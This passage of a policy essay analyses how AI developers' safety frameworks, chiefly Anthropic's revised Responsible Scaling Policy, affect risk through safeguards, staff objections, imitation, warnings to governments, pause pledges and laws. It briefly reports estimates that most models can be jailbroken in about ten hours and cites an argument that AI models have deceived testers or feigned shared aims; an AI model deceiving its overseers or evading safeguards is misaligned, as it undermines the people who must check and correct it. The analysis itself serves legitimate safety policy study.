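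This is an insider's account, but it is specific, and Karnofsky admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubts that it was a success, estimating that about ten hours of work will still jailbreak almost any model. Both could be right if the policy produced a great deal of work that only slightly hindered determined attackers.

The pressure worked less well for more dangerous models. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect model weights against state-backed hackers at the highest thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this protection in that time without drastically slowing development. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that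 the thresholds were further away. Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

Anthropic now publishes targets of this kind in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it. Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects, but a company that chooses its own targets can still choose easy ones.

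One way to check whether frameworks cause this work is to compare the dangers a company's framework covers with those it leaves out. AISI's testers needed much longer to get past biological safeguards than those against other harmful content, which fits the theory but also fits the simpler explanation that companies think biological weapons are worse and would have protected against them anyway. A more informative test would follow a danger that a company adds to its framework later. If spending on safeguards and the time needed to break them both rise after that date, and weren't already rising, the framework probably caused the increases.

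### A basis for staff to object

An employee who thinks a release is unsafe has a better chance of being heard if she can point to a rule. Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant decisions. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command can receive the reports. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Regular staff also receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

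None of this shows that an objection has ever changed a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on Risk Reports in most cases, and they also propose changes to the policy. The rewrite may also have weakened the staff's position. Previously, employees could argue that Anthropic had promised not to train a certain model without adequate safeguards. Now they would more often have to argue that the company has described a risk badly or fallen behind on a goal.

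Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, so the company could easily publish how many reports it received and how many led it to change a decision. A few documented cases would be good evidence for this route. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because staff may have had nothing to report or may have seen no point in reporting.

### Imitation by competitors

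A safeguard does more good when every developer has it, because blocked attackers have fewer alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of five developers adds 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk, and that a new filter blocks half of the harm. If one developer adopts it and half of the blocked harm happens anyway through other models, total risk falls by 0.05 points. If all five adopt it, and attackers who fail with one model fail with all of them, total risk falls by 0.5 points, ten times as much. A capable open-weight model would undermine this gain, because blocked attackers could use it instead.

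Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that some companies have since built biological filters like its own. OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, which is consistent with imitation, but they also had other reasons to adopt such policies. METR was promoting the idea, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* notes that the British government asked developers about such policies before its November 2023 summit. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and others published documents for the summit, so some of them might have written frameworks without Anthropic's example.

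The idea has also reached China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a model framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further work or release. The two organizations hope that Chinese companies will adopt it.

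Companies can copy a document without copying the work behind it. Karnofsky used to expect that competition over the wording of policies would improve what companies do. He now thinks that committed staff at a few companies do something useful, and that other companies then match the parts outsiders can see. If so, a rival may publish a risk report while leaving its filters weak. xAI has a framework, but its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models in FAR.AI's 2026 test. Repeating that test every few months would show whether the weaker companies catch up after a leading one publishes a new defence.

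### Warnings to governments

Anthropic also hoped that its thresholds would help governments anticipate danger. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would add its own safeguards and use the evidence to urge other developers and governments to act.

Anthropic now says that this mostly did not happen and blames a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies could help, but more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish them.

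Suppose the evidence is compatible with any yearly risk of catastrophe between 0.05 and 2 per cent. A developer that tolerates at most 0.1 per cent has to add safeguards, because it can't rule out a higher risk. Given the same evidence, a government that will restrict an industry only if somebody proves the risk is above 1 per cent can reasonably wait. Karnofsky expects developers to face this uncertainty for a long time.

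Developers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice must give a more modest warning. According to Zhang and colleagues, they estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level in their frameworks, so that the authorities can prepare. Researchers can later compare these estimates with what happened. Establishing whether officials use the warnings is harder, because it would require tracing a particular decision, such as stricter checks on DNA orders, back to a developer's warning.

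### Triggers for slowing down together

If developers or governments agreed in advance on a sign of danger, they could all slow down when it appeared, and none would fall behind by slowing down first. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty in which the most powerful states adopt if-then commitments. Each state would have a reason to check that the others complied. A critic objects that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop there, and asks how they would check on one another.

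People also have to take the sign seriously when it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that AI models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. One could reply that a sensible person in 2020 would have chosen the wrong signs, since a model can deceive testers without being able to do much damage. Either way, people who agree on a trigger years ahead may disagree about it once a model sets it off.

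Developers could find out how serious this problem is before anything depends on the answer. They could each independently apply the same draft trigger to the same test results and see how often their verdicts agree.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone

Anthropic promised in its earlier policies to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its new policy requires a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety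 measures, and its own are worse. Anthropic has no obligation to stop if a careless competitor is close behind, though it later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right.

Anthropic attributes the change to a combination of ambiguous evidence of danger, a political climate opposed to regulation, and safeguards at the highest levels that one company may be unable to build alone. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

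The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a six-month pause delays such a model by at most two months, and the rival's may be less well guarded. If the rival is a year behind, the same pause delays the model by the full six months. So it makes sense for Anthropic to limit its promise to times when it is well ahead. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and it has a strong commercial reason to think that rivals are close.

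A lone pause might also persuade others that the danger is real. Karnofsky doubts this because he thinks that in today's politics Anthropic would look deluded, that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit, and that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw. He also wrote in February that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses that summer are a partial counterexample, since its framework contributed to them, but they lasted weeks and Karnofsky was worried about pauses that could last years.

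Many critics regard the rewrite as a broken promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another says people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that the company always said it might revise the policy, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

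Another criticism seems harder to answer: Anthropic cites the lack of political will as a reason for dropping its pledge, but a leading AI company can influence that will. One commenter thinks Anthropic should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender replies that it already does a lot to promote outside audits and regulation, including by publishing what the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low. That is true, but a company sends a stronger signal by giving something up to have safeguards than by recommending them to the industry.

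Loss of trust in AI companies' safety commitments could make a joint slowdown less likely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now consider these commitments worthless. A company that expects its rivals to abandon a promise when it becomes hard to keep has little reason to make its own. But if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, its rivals are better off knowing that before they negotiate.

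### Laws modelled on frameworks

The legal route is the most developed. GovAI says that voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in Europe, California and New York. The laws clearly resemble the frameworks. The table is based on the summary by Zhang and colleagues.

| Law or code | What it takes from voluntary frameworks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A safety framework with levels of risk based on what models can do | A way to show compliance with binding law, and reports of the worst disruptions to infrastructure within two days |
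| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published framework that covers dangerous abilities and the safeguards they trigger | A duty to follow the framework, and reports within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025) | A detailed framework for tests and safeguards | A duty to carry it out, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

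The European code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the same obligations. These laws can therefore apply to companies that would never have written a framework, which reduces displacement.

Laws have not gone as far as Karnofsky once hoped, and he observes that none comes close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about what companies can do without slowing down, so it is much easier to require something that companies already do. This supports the idea that voluntary practice provides a template for law, but it also limits what the template can achieve, because legislators are unlikely to demand a safeguard against a danger if no company has one that works.

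How much the audits in Illinois's SB 315 could add depends on what the auditors must judge. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, but says this review will not assess the results. If the Illinois auditors have the same narrow task, they may add as little as independent certification apparently did in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

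In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge how these laws affect risk. New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. California's already has one known gap, since it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. A fair test would take companies that had no framework until a law required one, and compare how hard their models were to jailbreak before and after. If those companies publish frameworks but their models remain as easy to misuse as before, the law will have increased the number of frameworks without improving protection against misuse.

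### How frameworks could raise risk

The Federation of American Scientists supported frameworks in their first year but warned that they might make government action seem less urgent. A company that appears careful weakens the case for regulating it, and policymakers may come to rely on its promises.

A framework's effect on legislation could outweigh its direct benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk is 1 per cent with neither a framework nor a strong law, 0.8 per cent with a framework alone, and 0.2 per cent with a strong law. If the chance of a strong law is 50 per cent without frameworks, the expected risk is 0.6 per cent. If frameworks reassure legislators and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the expected risk rises to 0.68 per cent, even though frameworks lower the risk when there is no strong law. If frameworks give legislators a useful template and the chance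 rises to 60 per cent, the expected risk falls to 0.44 per cent. On these figures, frameworks lower the expected risk as long as the chance of a strong law stays above one in three.

Researchers can study whether frameworks reassure legislators, even though nobody can observe which laws would have passed without frameworks. They could give legislative staff the same description of a dangerous model, tell half of them that its developer has a safety framework, and ask all of them how urgently they would regulate. They could also read the testimony on bills like SB 53 and count how often opponents argued that voluntary commitments made the law unnecessary.

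Frameworks also use up people and money. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* guesses that about 60 per cent of the movable talent and funding in AI safety went into testing models and designing commitments, when it could have supported a campaign for direct limits on AI development. Another disputes how much technical talent METR took from other safety work. Karnofsky thinks the disappointing politics of recent years count even more strongly against campaigns for an immediate pause. If he is right, the diverted effort would not have achieved much in such a campaign.

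Finally, companies that measure themselves against one another may settle on a low standard. Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones encourage this. Anthropic's new policy also contains a promise that encourages a higher standard. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. To test whether such comparisons raise or lower the common standard, researchers could record each revision to the frameworks as stricter or looser and check whether it followed a similar change by a rival. They could start with the weakened pledges to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.
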